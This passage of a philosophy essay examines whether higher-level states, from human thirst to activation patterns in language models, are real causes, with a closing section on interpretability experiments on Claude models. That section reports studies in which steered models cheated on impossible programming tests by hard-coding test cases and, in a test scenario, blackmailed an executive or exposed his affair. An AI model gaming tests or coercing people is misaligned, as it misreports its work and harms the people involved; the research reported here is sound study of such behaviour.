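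It is also a long way from the shape of a molecule to Anna's thirst. Yates offers an example from neuroscience. A neuron's readiness to fire can rise and fall rhythmically, and the neuroscientist Pascal Fries suggested that groups of neurons communicate better when their rhythms are in step, since each group is then most sensitive when signals from the other are most likely to arrive. Many different rhythms can be in step, so this too is a multiply realisable pattern. Yates has since compared the lag between two rhythms to the angle between two bonds, while admitting that this is a vast oversimplification. (In an artificial neural network the comparison would be looser still, because a direction in the network's activations is not a direction in physical space.)

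The neural pattern might have the kind of influence that an angle has. Whether thirst also has it depends on what kind of property thirst is. Yates accepts Kim's view that properties we define by their causal roles have no new powers of their own. If thirst is one of these properties, the neural pattern may have an irreducible influence that thirst lacks.

### Constraints that select

Pinheiro da Silva thinks structure does more than an angle does. In his 2023 thesis, he argued against the causal closure of the physical. By 2026 he had come to think that hylomorphists should keep a modest form of it, mostly for historical reasons. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, vitalists such as Hans Driesch thought that living things needed special biological forces. Biologists then explained one supposed exception after another by describing what the parts of living things do, and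 the discoveries about DNA and RNA ended the dispute. Hylomorphists also reject vitalism, so Pinheiro da Silva argues that they already accept the part of closure worth keeping, the claim that no nonphysical forces supplement those of physics.

Pinheiro da Silva treats structure as a constraint, meaning a condition on a whole system that, without exerting a force, limits which physically possible states occur. He follows the philosophers García-Valdecasas and Sánchez-Cañizares, who describe this as selection. In their words, "the fundamental laws of physics show no preference for potential configurations", so something else must account for which configuration becomes actual. Pinheiro da Silva compares this to Aristotle's distinction between potency and act, where physics provides the range of possibilities and structure helps determine which of them is realised.

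The laws of physics alone do not single out one configuration. Newton's laws are compatible with a solar system of eight planets and with one of eighty. If the laws determine anything, they do so together with the state of the world at some earlier time, and that state can settle which configuration results. To make a difference, a constraint would have to select among possibilities that the laws and the complete physical state together leave open. Pinheiro da Silva thinks he has found two cases where something close to this happens.

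### Electrons on a doughnut

The case from physics is the fractional quantum Hall effect. Physicists confine electrons to a very thin layer, cool it almost to absolute zero and apply a strong magnetic field at right angles to it. They then measure the Hall conductivity, which relates a current along the layer to the voltage across it, and find that its values form steps. In natural units, some steps are whole numbers, which physicists can explain by treating the electrons more or less individually. Others are fractions such as one third, which depend on the electrons acting together.

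The strong field forces all the electrons into the lowest energy level. At the step for one third, this level has three times as many places as there are electrons. Even ten electrons can fill thirty places in about 30 million ways. These arrangements all have the same kinetic energy, so only the repulsion between electrons makes some lower in energy than others. The repulsion produces a strange kind of liquid rather than the crystal one might expect. Disturbances in this liquid behave like particles with a third of an electron's charge, although no electron has split.

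Pinheiro da Silva argues that the law of repulsion between pairs of electrons cannot alone explain whether the electrons form a crystal or a liquid, because it is compatible with both. The outcome also depends on the filling factor, the ratio of electrons to available places, which is a property of the whole system.

But the filling factor follows from the number of electrons, the strength of the field and the area of the layer, and a full microphysical description would include all three, even though the force law doesn't specify the number of electrons. By his own account, the liquid forms instead of the crystal because quantum correlations give it slightly less energy. These correlations do belong to the electrons jointly and not to any single pair. However, physicists have calculated the liquid state for small numbers of electrons by starting from the electrons, the field and the repulsion,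 which suggests that the complete microphysical description does determine which state forms.

His stronger argument concerns topology, the features of a surface that survive stretching and bending. The relevant feature is the number of holes, *g*, which is zero for a sphere and one for a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A liquid with filling factor 1/*k* has *k*^*g* different states with the lowest possible energy, so when *k* is 3, it has one such state on a sphere and three on a torus. Yet two electrons five nanometres apart repel each other equally strongly on either surface. Since the local interactions are the same in both cases, Pinheiro da Silva concludes that they cannot be the whole explanation for the number of states.

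He describes the topology as something experimenters can vary, but that seems too strong. A field that pointed outwards everywhere on a sphere or a torus would need a magnetic monopole inside, and nobody has found one. Real samples are flat layers, and the figures for spheres and tori come from theory. This does not undermine the philosophical point, since the theory is well established and one can ask what it implies.

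What it implies depends on what "local" means. You can't tell from any one small patch of a surface whether the surface has a hole in it, but you can tell from a description of every patch and how the patches join up. Similarly, the same local law governs how each short stretch vibrates in a straight wire and in a hoop made of the same wire. The two sound different notes because a wave on the hoop has to match up with itself after going all the way round. Nobody concludes that a full physical description of the wire couldn't account for the notes. Electron waves on a torus likewise have to match up in both directions round the ring, and physicists include this requirement in the mathematical set-up from which they derive the three states.

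Pinheiro da Silva accepts that topology is physical in a broad sense and that one can dispute whether it is "higher-level". He also offers a more modest reading, on which topology is simply a difference-maker. This reading is clearly right, and it refutes anyone who holds that forces between neighbouring particles settle everything. A physicalist who responds by adding the topology of the whole surface to the base makes a real concession, because the base then no longer consists only of small things and their interactions. But Kim's relation R could be as complicated as one liked, and Robinson, who spoke of the elements being in the right places and affecting one another in the right ways, could probably count the shape of the surface as part of their being in the right places.

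The case is also an odd example of selection, because topology determines how many lowest-energy states there are (three on a torus) but not which one the electrons are in.

### A plant enzyme in a bacterium

The biological case comes from the scientists Jaeger and Calkins, who in 2011 described a cell's interlocking processes, such as copying DNA and building proteins, as its operating system. To build proteins, a cell needs transfer RNAs, small molecules that deliver the amino acids. These start out with an extra stretch at one end, which an enzyme called RNase P cuts off. In bacteria, the part of RNase P that does the cutting is a piece of RNA about 400 units long, helped by a small protein. In the mitochondria and chloroplasts of plants, a protein called PRORP1 does the same job by a different chemical mechanism and contains no RNA.

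Biologists removed the bacterial enzyme's RNA from *E. coli* and gave the bacteria the plant gene for PRORP1. The bacteria survived and reproduced normally. Pinheiro da Silva infers that the cell's functional requirement that something cut transfer RNAs quickly enough acts as a selection rule. This rule allows two very different molecules and excludes others that could in principle cut the same chemical bond. He grants that every cut has a complete molecular explanation but denies that the molecules alone explain why these enzymes persist and others do not.

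If "the molecules" means the enzyme alone, he is obviously right, because nobody could tell from PRORP1's structure whether a bacterium would survive without it. But the operating system also consists of molecules. A complete description of a bacterium would include its unfinished transfer RNAs and everything that depends on them. If the enzyme failed to cut these RNAs, the cell would run short of proteins and stop dividing. Each step would be an ordinary chemical event, and the requirement is not something additional that removes defective enzymes.

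One can say the same about evolution. Some ancient cells had enzymes that cut well, and those cells left descendants, while others did not. Nobody could write down that whole history, but it consists of physical events. A description of the earlier cells and their surroundings includes it, even though a microphysical description of the enzyme today does not.

Such a description would not make it obvious that any molecule would do if it cut transfer RNAs fast enough. The experiment is excellent evidence for this generalisation. Swapping the molecule while keeping the function left the outcome unchanged, which supports treating the function as a difference-maker, as List and Menzies treat Anna's thirst. Pinheiro da Silva foresees the complaint that he has only rediscovered multiple realisability, and answers that the molecular basis cannot explain why only some configurations persist. But this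 answer works only if the molecular basis is limited to the enzyme itself.

### Does the revised closure principle let Kim back in?

Pinheiro da Silva replaces Robinson's microphysical closure with a weaker principle, that every physical effect at the fundamental level has a sufficient physical cause at that level, and that no nonphysical forces supplement or violate those of fundamental physics. He drops the claim that the fundamental level completely determines and explains everything, and says that level may be "causally continuous without being causally exhaustive".

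The principle is enough to exclude vitalism and some forms of dualism, and it is also all Kim needs. If a constraint on Anna's whole brain helps to cause an ion to move in one of her neurons, then by the revised principle the movement also has a sufficient cause at the fundamental level. If the constraint is distinct from this cause, Kim's argument applies again. The constraint exerts no force, which answers Robinson but doesn't help against Kim, because his exclusion principle applies to causes of every kind.

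The word "sufficient" is also hard to apply to the two cases. Pinheiro da Silva says that the microphysical facts leave the outcome open until we add a constraint. If so, no cause made up of those facts alone is sufficient. But if the sufficient cause includes the constraint, the constraint belongs to the fundamental level and is no longer a separate, higher-level cause.

He could claim only, as he does at one point, that every physical effect will have a physical cause. A partial cause would satisfy that claim, as it would on Nolan's view of causation, and constraints could then supply the rest of the cause. But he would need a case in which the complete physical state leaves something out, and neither electrons on a torus nor bacteria with plant enzymes seems to be one.

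Indeterministic laws don't easily solve the problem either. Yates notes that if the laws are indeterministic, we can take a sufficient cause to be one that fixes the chances of its effect. Suppose the fundamental state gives the ion a 30 per cent chance of moving. If a higher-level constraint raised the chance to 40 per cent, the fundamental state would not have fixed the chance, and closure would be false. If the chance stayed at 30 per cent, it is hard to see what difference the constraint made.

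Pinheiro da Silva's remaining option is to reject the exclusion principle, on the grounds that limiting the possibilities is different from producing an outcome. He agrees with Yates that there is more to causation than exerting a force, but they disagree about how much the physical base leaves open. Pinheiro da Silva finds geometry too limited an example, because all the spatial relations between two charges and a point together determine the angle. He thinks the quantum Hall effect goes further, because even a complete local description leaves the outcome open. He also says that Yates protects closure by letting "physical" cover structure, whereas he himself would rather keep closure as a claim about the bottom level.

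If a complete description has to include the shape of the surface, however, the quantum Hall case is much like the charges. The number of holes follows from how all the patches join up, just as the angle follows from the distances, and in both cases the structural feature is what matters to the result. Yates's account then fits Pinheiro da Silva's own example better than the idea of selection does. It is also less vulnerable to Kim's argument, because it doesn't require the base to be insufficient. Yates can say that the base is sufficient *because* it has this structure, much as a key opens a lock because of its shape, so the base and its structure are not competing causes.

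Kim could accept that comparison and still say that a key's shape is nothing over and above where its metal is. A key's shape is also a very modest sort of form. Pinheiro da Silva concedes that perhaps none of the features he discusses is a form in the hylomorphist's sense, and calls them only a plausible place to start. He thinks Simpson's recent work on quantum mechanics is compatible with his revised closure principle. In Simpson's theory, the large-scale surroundings of particles change the equations that govern them, without adding a fundamental force. If nature works like that, a list of the particles and their usual interactions would not settle everything about how they behave, which the example of electrons on the torus failed to establish.

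## Can a whole determine the powers of its own parts?

Jaworski, Yates and Pinheiro da Silva all leave the particles' powers unchanged, so Kim can always answer that the particles in their arrangement were already enough to cause the effect. Transformative hylomorphists deny that the particles were enough, because they think the powers or identities of the parts come to depend on the whole. What an ion in Anna's brain can do therefore depends on its being part of Anna.

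They target step 4 of Kim's argument, which says that B1, the physical base of Anna's thirst, is sufficient for the later physical state B2. Suppose B1 consists of particles with only the powers they have apart from any larger whole. According to Simpson, those powers are indeterminate and "never sufficient for determining the facts about where the matter ends up". In that case, step 4 is false. Now suppose B1 consists of particles with the powers they have as parts of Anna. B1 may then be sufficient for B2, but because this sufficiency depends on Anna, it gives little reason to call her redundant.

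Keeping B1 and dropping E1 was appealing partly because E1 rests on B1. If B1 gets its powers from the whole, that reason no longer favours B1, though Kim could still insist that a sufficient cause excludes all others, wherever it gets its powers. So the reply has force if parts do depend on wholes in this way. It is much harder to say what this dependence consists in and why anyone should believe in it.

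### Koons's dilemma

Robert Koons gives the most detailed account of how a whole could determine the powers of its parts. He starts from the dilemma he raised against Rea. If the whole has no new powers, hylomorphism is just materialism, but if it does have them, the whole looks like a separate substance.

Koons (2019), in *Thermal substances*, makes a similar argument about location against emergentists such as Timothy O'Connor, who treat both the whole and its particles as basic. If Anna's location and the locations of her particles are all basic facts, then the region she fills is determined twice. If her location comes from theirs, Koons says, she is only a heap. If theirs come from hers, the particles are not basic after all. The step from a derived location to a heap is rather quick, since Anna could get her location from her particles and still have some other power that they lack.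 But the example shows why Koons wants dependence in both directions. He needs Anna to depend on her parts because otherwise she would be a separate thing, and he needs them to depend on her enough that she is not idle.

Koons (2014) considers six ways of relating a whole to its parts before settling on a seventh. The most drastic is to say that Anna has no actual parts, so there are none to compete with her as causes. "Anna's heart" would then refer to Anna herself, considered as something that pumps blood. Her powers would have to vary from place to place, because she pumps blood in the middle of her chest and makes bile lower down. Koons objects that this makes regions of space joint owners of her powers. It is also hard to say what moves when her blood circulates. One could add that the heart exists potentially, as something Anna could leave behind. But Aristotle held that a severed hand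 is a hand in name only. If the same is true of hearts, no heart could exist outside Anna, so she could not contain one potentially in this sense.

Alternatively, Anna's parts are real but could exist only in a whole of the right kind. (A stricter version, on which her heart could exist only in Anna, would rule out transplants. Koons suggests that a heart in transit is still part of the donor.) This may be plausible for hearts, but it has a strange consequence for atoms. The carbon atom in Alice's sweet tea would cease to exist when it became part of her, and another would replace it. In 2014, Koons thought this was fatal because nothing would persist, as Aristotle's matter does, when one substance turns into another. If one change could happen with nothing persisting through it, he argues, then every change could, and the world would then be a static block of qualities in which nothing really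 changes. Many philosophers believe we live in such a block, so his argument will mainly persuade other Aristotelians.

Koons next considers what keeps things in existence. Perhaps Anna sustains her atoms for as long as they belong to her, although they existed before her and will outlast her. Then they depend on her, but she does not depend on them, and nothing rules out her being a separate substance. Or perhaps the cooperation of her parts sustains Anna. Koons likes this idea because it lets him identify her form with a process, her life, in which her parts participate. But then the parts seem to do all the causing.

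To give Anna a causal role, Koons proposes that powers migrate from the parts to the whole. He also thinks that a thing's nature consists of its basic powers and that nothing survives a change of nature, so he distinguishes two levels of power in a particle. An electron's primary powers are powers to combine with other particles into wholes of various kinds, and it never loses them. Its mass and charge are secondary powers. It has one set of secondary powers on its own and another inside Anna. The second set may be exactly like the first, but the electron gets it from her. Koons allows exceptions. If some particles in her body can interact with passing neutrinos, and this has nothing to do with her being alive, they may keep that power. Migration by itself makes the parts depend on Anna without making her depend on them.

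The philosopher Brian Cutter suggested to Koons that the parts might keep all their old powers and merely become subordinate to the ends of the whole. Anna's heart, for example, would beat for the sake of her life. Koons answers that if such ends make no difference to anything physical, they are "mere embellishments or decorations".

O'Connor has suggested what might seem a simpler view, that an organism like Anna acts on her particles directly. She could alter the paths of a few electrons in her synapses, and the rest would follow from ordinary physics. Koons objects that this gives animals the wrong powers. On his view, an animal's basic power is to move its limbs in response to what it senses, and moving electrons around in synapses is at most a consequence of that. He is probably right about how we think of animals, but O'Connor's proposal would tell a physiologist what to look for.

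### A heart as a sustaining instrument

Koons calls his own theory "parts as sustaining instruments". It combines three of these ideas: the parts sustain the whole, get their powers from it, and serve its ends. The theory has two main conditions.

1. Anna exists at noon because of a process that lasted until noon and in which her parts took part.
2. For every causal power Anna has, some part of her has a power that comes at least partly from it, and the exercise of the part's power would contribute to Anna's natural ends.

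*Another Motivation for First Matter*, a critique of Koons's theory, illustrates the second condition with the heart. An animal's power to circulate its blood gives its heart the power to pump. The heart's power to pump gives certain pacemaker cells their power to produce electrical signals, and so on down to the elementary particles. Anna therefore circulates her blood by having a heart that pumps, not by pushing the blood directly. Koons hopes this avoids dualism, because Anna can act on one part of her body only through another.

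But the heart can pump only because of Anna, and Anna is alive only because her heart pumps. This looks like the kind of circle Kim objected to. He argued that a property cannot emerge from certain lower-level conditions and bring about those conditions at the same moment. Koons answers that the parts get their powers from the whole at each moment, while the activity of the parts keeps the whole in existence over time.

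```
11:59              12:00              12:01

Anna            -> Anna            -> Anna
  |            /     |            /     |
  | powers    /      | powers    /      | powers
  v          / life  v          / life  v
her parts --/      her parts --/      her parts
```

The vertical arrows show dependence at a moment, and the sloping ones show dependence over time. Anna's heart at noon gets its power to pump from Anna at noon, who exists because of what her heart and other parts were doing before noon. Nothing in the diagram depends on itself. Koons also considers reversing all the arrows, so that the whole gets its powers from the parts at each moment and keeps the parts in existence over time. He rejects this because atoms exist before and after the organisms they belong to, so their persistence would need one explanation inside an organism and a different one outside it. He also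 thinks the whole could then no longer act through its parts.

The zigzag also helps with exclusion. Kim refused to count E1 as a link in the chain from B1 to B2 because E1 rests on B1 at the same moment. Yates had the same problem with his angle. But Anna at noon depends on what her parts did *earlier*, so she can be a link in the chain.

How much an organism contributes depends on where its own powers come from. Cutter points out that an organism's powers seem too coarse to account for the powers of its particles. For example, the power to digest does not settle which molecule in Anna's stomach breaks first, or how fast. Koons replies that this is true of the powers all human beings share, but that Anna's powers at a given moment are much more specific, because her human nature and the primary powers of her actual particles jointly produce them.

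This answers Cutter, but it attributes a great deal to the particles. Koons says that the nature of each elementary particle anticipates, so to speak, every kind of whole the particle could join. If so, the right particles with their primary powers, arranged in the right way, seem to guarantee both that a human being is there and what she can do. Kim could include these primary powers in B1 and say that everything Anna does was already latent in her particles. In his 2019 paper, Koons makes this complaint about one version of emergentism, whose emergent powers he calls "simply latent joint powers of those parts". His own 2014 theory seems open to the same complaint.

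*Another Motivation for First Matter* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Koons says that a real change of form alters the natures of a body's components. But he also says that the particles in Anna keep their primary powers, in which their natures consist, and gain and lose only secondary ones. Joining Anna therefore does not alter their natures, so by Koons's own standard they are still substances and she is only a collection of them.

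### Parts that lose their distinctness

Anna Marmodoro avoids this result because she thinks parts lose their own identities when they enter a substance. She starts from Aristotle's puzzle about the syllable "BA", which is more than the letters B and A, since the letters could be written far apart. Adding a third item to join them does not help, because something would then have to join all three. So form cannot be one more part. Marmodoro concludes that form is a principle that strips the elements of their distinctness and gives them a new identity that depends on the whole.

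Koons and Simpson both find it hard to say what Marmodoro means when she says that elements lose their distinctness in a substance. If she means that two things become literally identical, her claim conflicts with the usual logic of identity. Koons's most charitable suggestion is that new elements replace the original ones and could not exist outside the whole. Simpson thinks it is simpler to read Marmodoro as saying that a substance has no actual parts.

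On Simpson's reading, Kim's argument does not apply to Anna, because she has no parts to compete with. But he reports that Marmodoro takes this unity to be the result of a conceptual act. An electron, for example, consists of the powers of mass, spin and charge. Nature holds these powers together, but scientists think of them as belonging to a single subject. Unlike the powers, that subject depends for its existence on how scientists think. So Kim can ask whether the powers are enough to move a finger, however many subjects we assign them to. If they are, Anna is a cause only because of how we count subjects, and most hylomorphists want much more than that.

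On Patrick Toner's view, too, nothing at the level of the atoms competes with the whole. *Another Motivation for First Matter* reports that he thinks atoms lose all their causal powers when they compose a substance, and that a substance is distinguished by powers its atoms could not have had by working together, such as free will. But he thinks most of what bodies do can be explained from the bottom up. The critique infers that a person on Toner's theory would choose by means of her form and digest by means of her matter, and so would be two things after all. Koons avoids this problem because his second condition requires every causal power of the whole to work through some part.

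### Matter with no powers of its own

Simpson keeps Koons's zigzag but changes what lies at the bottom of it. In 2014, Koons required a part's powers to come at least *partly* from the whole, and Simpson drops the "partly". For Simpson, matter considered apart from any substance has no definite powers except the power to become definite in different ways in different substances. Nothing that Anna does is then latent in her particles, because they have no natures of their own. This version answers Kim most directly, because without some whole, B1 is not even a definite physical state, let alone a sufficient cause.

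Koons has moved the same way. In 2014 he took form to be a process and matter to include particles that last through every change. Simpson reports that he now takes form to be a particular instance of a nature and matter to be something with no nature at all, which the scholastics called prime matter. He has also given up the lasting particles. In *Remnants of Substances*, Koons (2020) writes, "Substances are not in any sense composed of particles." His reasons come from physics. If two photons form a single system, for example, it makes no sense to ask which of them is polarised, just as it makes no sense to ask which of the two dollars in a bank account you paid in first. He concludes that particles are potential ways for a substance to act on other things, rather than individual things.

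Koons (2022), in *Essential Thermochemical and Biological Powers*, discusses a case similar to that of Alice's carbon atom. The water in his veins is chemically just like the water he drank, but he says it cannot be the same water. The water in the glass was a substance in its own right, while the water in his veins exists only "virtually", as an aspect of what his body can do. He admits that this is a disadvantage of his theory but accepts it. The disadvantage is fairly serious. Physiologists feed people sugar containing a rare form of carbon, later detect that carbon in their breath, and naturally suppose that they have followed some atoms through the body. Koons would have to say that they followed a series of exact replacements. In 2014 he rejected a view with much the same consequence because it left nothing to persist through the change. On his 2022 view, prime matter persists, but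 nobody could trace it because it has no features.

Koons may also have abandoned the separation between the two directions, since in 2025 he wrote that the whole and its parts determine each other *simultaneously*. Presumably he means that form and matter explain different things about a substance. But the difference in time kept the zigzag from being circular, so he now needs this difference in explanation to prevent circularity.

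### What quantum mechanics allows

Simpson thinks quantum mechanics leaves room to doubt that particles have definite powers of their own, although he knows most philosophers will reply that physics has already shown they do. The theory describes a physical system with a wave function, which gives the probability of each result a measurement could have. While the system is left alone, its wave function changes smoothly, according to Schrödinger's equation. But after someone measures the system, for example by counting the photons in a light wave without destroying them, physicists have to replace the old wave function with one that fits the result. They call this abrupt change collapse. Schrödinger's equation does not produce it, and physicists disagree about what does.

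In 2018, the physicist Barbara Drossel and the cosmologist George Ellis proposed that a particle's surroundings make its wave function collapse. On their account, the random motion of heat inside a measuring device acts back on the particle being measured. This adds terms to Schrödinger's equation that depend on the particular device and cause the collapse. If Drossel and Ellis are right, a particle's behavior depends partly on large-scale properties of its surroundings, such as temperature, so no single microscopic law covers every particle everywhere. Microphysical closure, the principle Robinson relied on, would then be false.

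Other interpretations of quantum mechanics keep closure under physical laws. In the GRW theory, named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, wave functions collapse at random. This almost never happens to a single particle, but it happens so often in large objects that we never see them in two places at once. In Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's theory, the wave function never collapses, and it guides particles that always have definite positions. Simpson considers both theories contrived, but he can't appeal to experiments that favour contextual collapse, because he says it is empirically equivalent to other interpretations. Koons concedes that "no one can be forced by quantum mechanics to embrace hylomorphism". The philosopher of physics Hans Halvorson goes further, saying he knows of "very few real arguments" that quantum physics undermines reductive physicalism. Koons and colleagues, including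 Simpson, Ellis and Drossel, have replied to him by defending the limited validity of quantum mechanics. Yet even Simpson, in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, outlines a version of hylomorphism on which the whole cosmos has mental properties and closure under physical laws remains intact.

So physics is compatible with microphysical closure but doesn't require it. This helps hylomorphists against Robinson, but less against Kim, whose weaker principle allows the sufficient physical cause to be of any size, such as a warm measuring device or a warm brain.

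### Do electrons behave differently inside a brain?

As far as anyone can tell, electrons in Anna's brain repel one another just as electrons in a copper wire do. But if Anna determines the powers of her electrons, one might expect them to behave differently from electrons elsewhere. Cutter put this objection to Koons, asking why the electrons in Anna's brain should get their power to repel from her when electrons in a wire plainly have it without her.

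Koons replies with an analogy. He could speak even if there were no government, but belonging to a political community extends his power of speech, because he can also speak as a juror or at a town meeting. He says electrons can likewise do things inside an organism that they could not do outside it. The analogy shows that membership can give a thing new powers. But the juror's larynx makes the same sounds it would make anywhere, and its power to make them does not come from the court. The court only makes those sounds count towards a verdict. Koons uses the analogy again when he discusses subordination to an end, the option he dismissed because it leaves the whole with no causal role.

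He also points out that his theory does not require electrons to behave differently. An electron in Anna could have a power to repel exactly like the one it has in a wire, and the two would still be different powers because they have different sources. This means that no measurement on electrons could refute the theory, but it also gives up most of what the theory was supposed to achieve. A physicist who had studied electrons only in wires could then correctly predict where the electrons in Anna's brain will go without knowing that she exists, so her presence would make no difference to where they go.

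The later theory offers a better response, which is that nobody has ever observed an electron on its own. Koons holds that the inorganic world consists of thermal substances, his term for bodies of matter with properties such as temperature and chemical composition. An electron in a wire therefore gets its powers from a larger whole too. When we find that electrons behave alike in wires and in brains, we have compared two kinds of whole and have not discovered what electrons are like by themselves. This undercuts the assumption behind Cutter's question, but it leaves hylomorphists to explain a large coincidence, that wires, oceans, stars and people all give their electrons exactly the same charge. A physicist can say that this is simply what electrons are like, and that is a good reason to prefer the physicist's view until hylomorphists have their own explanation.

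Simpson can say instead that electrons behave slightly differently in different surroundings, because the terms that contextual collapse adds to the equation vary with those surroundings. That would be a discovery about nature rather than a redescription of it. But the terms come from heat and the physics of solids, which raises a second problem.

### The powers of any warm body

The theory of contextual collapse does not involve minds. Koons illustrates this with a variation on Schrödinger's cat, in which a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes either melts an ice cube in a box or leaves it frozen. On Koons's account, the ice is never in a mixture of the two states, because being solid belongs to the form of the ice as a whole and not to the quantum state of its particles. The ice therefore settles the outcome without anyone looking. Koons welcomes this because it means that physics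 does not need consciousness to explain measurement.

But then there is as much reason to think that the water in Anna's kettle determines what its parts do as to think that Anna determines what hers do. Shortly after the accident, Godehard's remains are still about as warm as he was, so they would collapse wave functions just as well. Even if this kind of power shows that microphysical closure is false, having it does not distinguish a person from water, and it does not show that anyone's thirst moves their finger.

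Koons and Simpson can fairly say that they used heat to remove an obstacle, not to explain thought. If temperature can affect what particles do without adding a mysterious force, we can no longer assume that large things never affect small ones. Ellis thinks the pattern repeats, with chemistry shaping physics and biology shaping chemistry. Koons likewise argues that once we have found irreducible powers in magnets and superconductors, we should not be surprised to find more in animals. He says an animal's soul (his word for the form of a living thing) can guide how microscopic symmetries break, so that one of several equally possible outcomes occurs, without adding a new force or violating conservation laws.

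However, philosophers have to settle case by case whether the pattern repeats, and even the case of magnets is open to dispute. Koons argues that physicists can represent sharp differences between phases, such as solid and liquid, only in models with infinitely many particles, and he concludes that something besides the particles is responsible for these differences. Critics usually reply that a very large finite system behaves almost exactly like an infinite one, so the infinite model is a convenient approximation. If the soul made one outcome more frequent than the microscopic laws predict, careful measurements ought to reveal it, but if it left the frequencies unchanged, it is hard to say how it guides the outcomes.

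Simpson and Koons have themselves asked how we can tell one form from another in a world with entanglement, which links the states of separate particles. If the particles in Anna's brain share a joint state with particles outside her, the whole that determines their powers may be something much larger than Anna.

Koons denies supervenience, which Jaworski accepted, and this denial bears directly on minds. Although he agrees that nothing large can change without some microscopic change, he thinks the arrangement of the particles does not fix which chemical substance or organism is present. So two people alike in every particle could differ in thirst, and their fingers could move differently as a result. Evidence that this happens would count far more against Kim than any theory of measurement. Neither Koons nor Simpson offers any, and the evidence for supervenience gives some reason to expect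 that nobody will find it.

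## What do experiments show about the causal role of a network's high-level states?

A researcher can copy an artificial neural network exactly, read every number inside it, change some of those numbers and run it again on the same input. Nobody can copy a person particle for particle and check whether the copy is thirsty too.

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, combines the results and passes a new list to the next layer. The multipliers, called weights, are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude turns text into activations and then calculates a probability for each possible next word.

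A single activation rarely means much, since it may be large for several unrelated topics, so researchers look for patterns across many activations. A list of a thousand activations defines a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a pattern often corresponds to a direction in that space. If the activations lie far along one direction whenever a text is about Texas, researchers may say that the direction represents Texas. Being far along it is a high-level state, because this describes the activations by what they represent instead of listing them. The state supervenes on the activations, because their values determine how far along the direction they lie.

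The direction might correlate with Texas without affecting the output. To test this, researchers change the pattern while keeping the input the same, and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts.

### From Texas to California

Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned to link the whole phrase directly to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step. They trained a second network, which was easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model using 30 million components called features, many of which are active only for one recognisable topic. They then traced how the features affected one another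 and found that "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

The tracing used the imitation, so its result was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed activations in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. Finally, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt was still about Dallas.

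The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. They also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route. Their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The Texas case is good evidence that such intermediate states exist, but weak evidence about how much of the model's behaviour they explain.

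Lindsey and colleagues also had the model write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. It then ended that line with "rabbit". Suppressing these features at the line break and adding features for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word. The same intervention at any other point had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. Like Gabriel's desire for wine on the morning of his shopping trip, the state comes before what it affects, so it isn't merely an aspect of an activity already under way.

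### Desperation and cheating

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories per word. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed some patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left a direction for each emotion, such as desperation. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

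In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then pushed the model's activations along one emotion direction while it read half of the activities, and left the other half alone as a control. A push towards "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and a push towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. In chess, a 212-point lead means winning about 77 per cent of the time. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the emotion had tracked the model's preferences before the intervention.

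A second experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from "desperate" by one tenth of their typical size, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time. With an equal push towards "desperate", it cheated about 70 per cent of the time. "Calm" had roughly the opposite effect, with the model cheating about 65 per cent of the time when pushed away from it and about 10 per cent when pushed towards it.

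Pushes in opposite directions had opposite effects, which would not be expected if any disturbance made the model cheat. In one published example, the model cheated after a push towards "desperate" without any clear sign of desperation in what it wrote, so the push does not seem to work only by making the model write frantic sentences that then lead it to cheat. The state also occurs without a push. In one ordinary run, the activations moved along the "desperate" direction as the tests kept failing, and moved back after a cheat passed.

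A stronger push does not always have a stronger effect. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, a moderate push towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but a stronger one made it less common. This was apparently because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten him with. That result is hard to describe without mentioning what the state represents.

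### Reports about planted states

States like these might also affect what a model says about them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found directions for 50 words, told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might plant a thought in its activations, and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and then identified it correctly. When a direction was added at the best layer and strength, the model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything.

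To test whether the pushes simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey applied them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random directions had some effect, but only at about four times the strength, and the model then reported a planted thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify what it was, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues confirmed that detection works across many prompts without false alarms. They traced this ability mainly to the later stage of training that turns a text predictor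 into an assistant.

Here the planted state resembles the soprano's note, which shatters the glass whatever it means. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the model outputs "yes" because its activations are unusual, regardless of whether the planted state represents bread or betrayal. The content matters only when the model then produces the right word. So a single intervention can have one effect because it is unusual and another because of what it represents, and researchers need different controls to separate the two.

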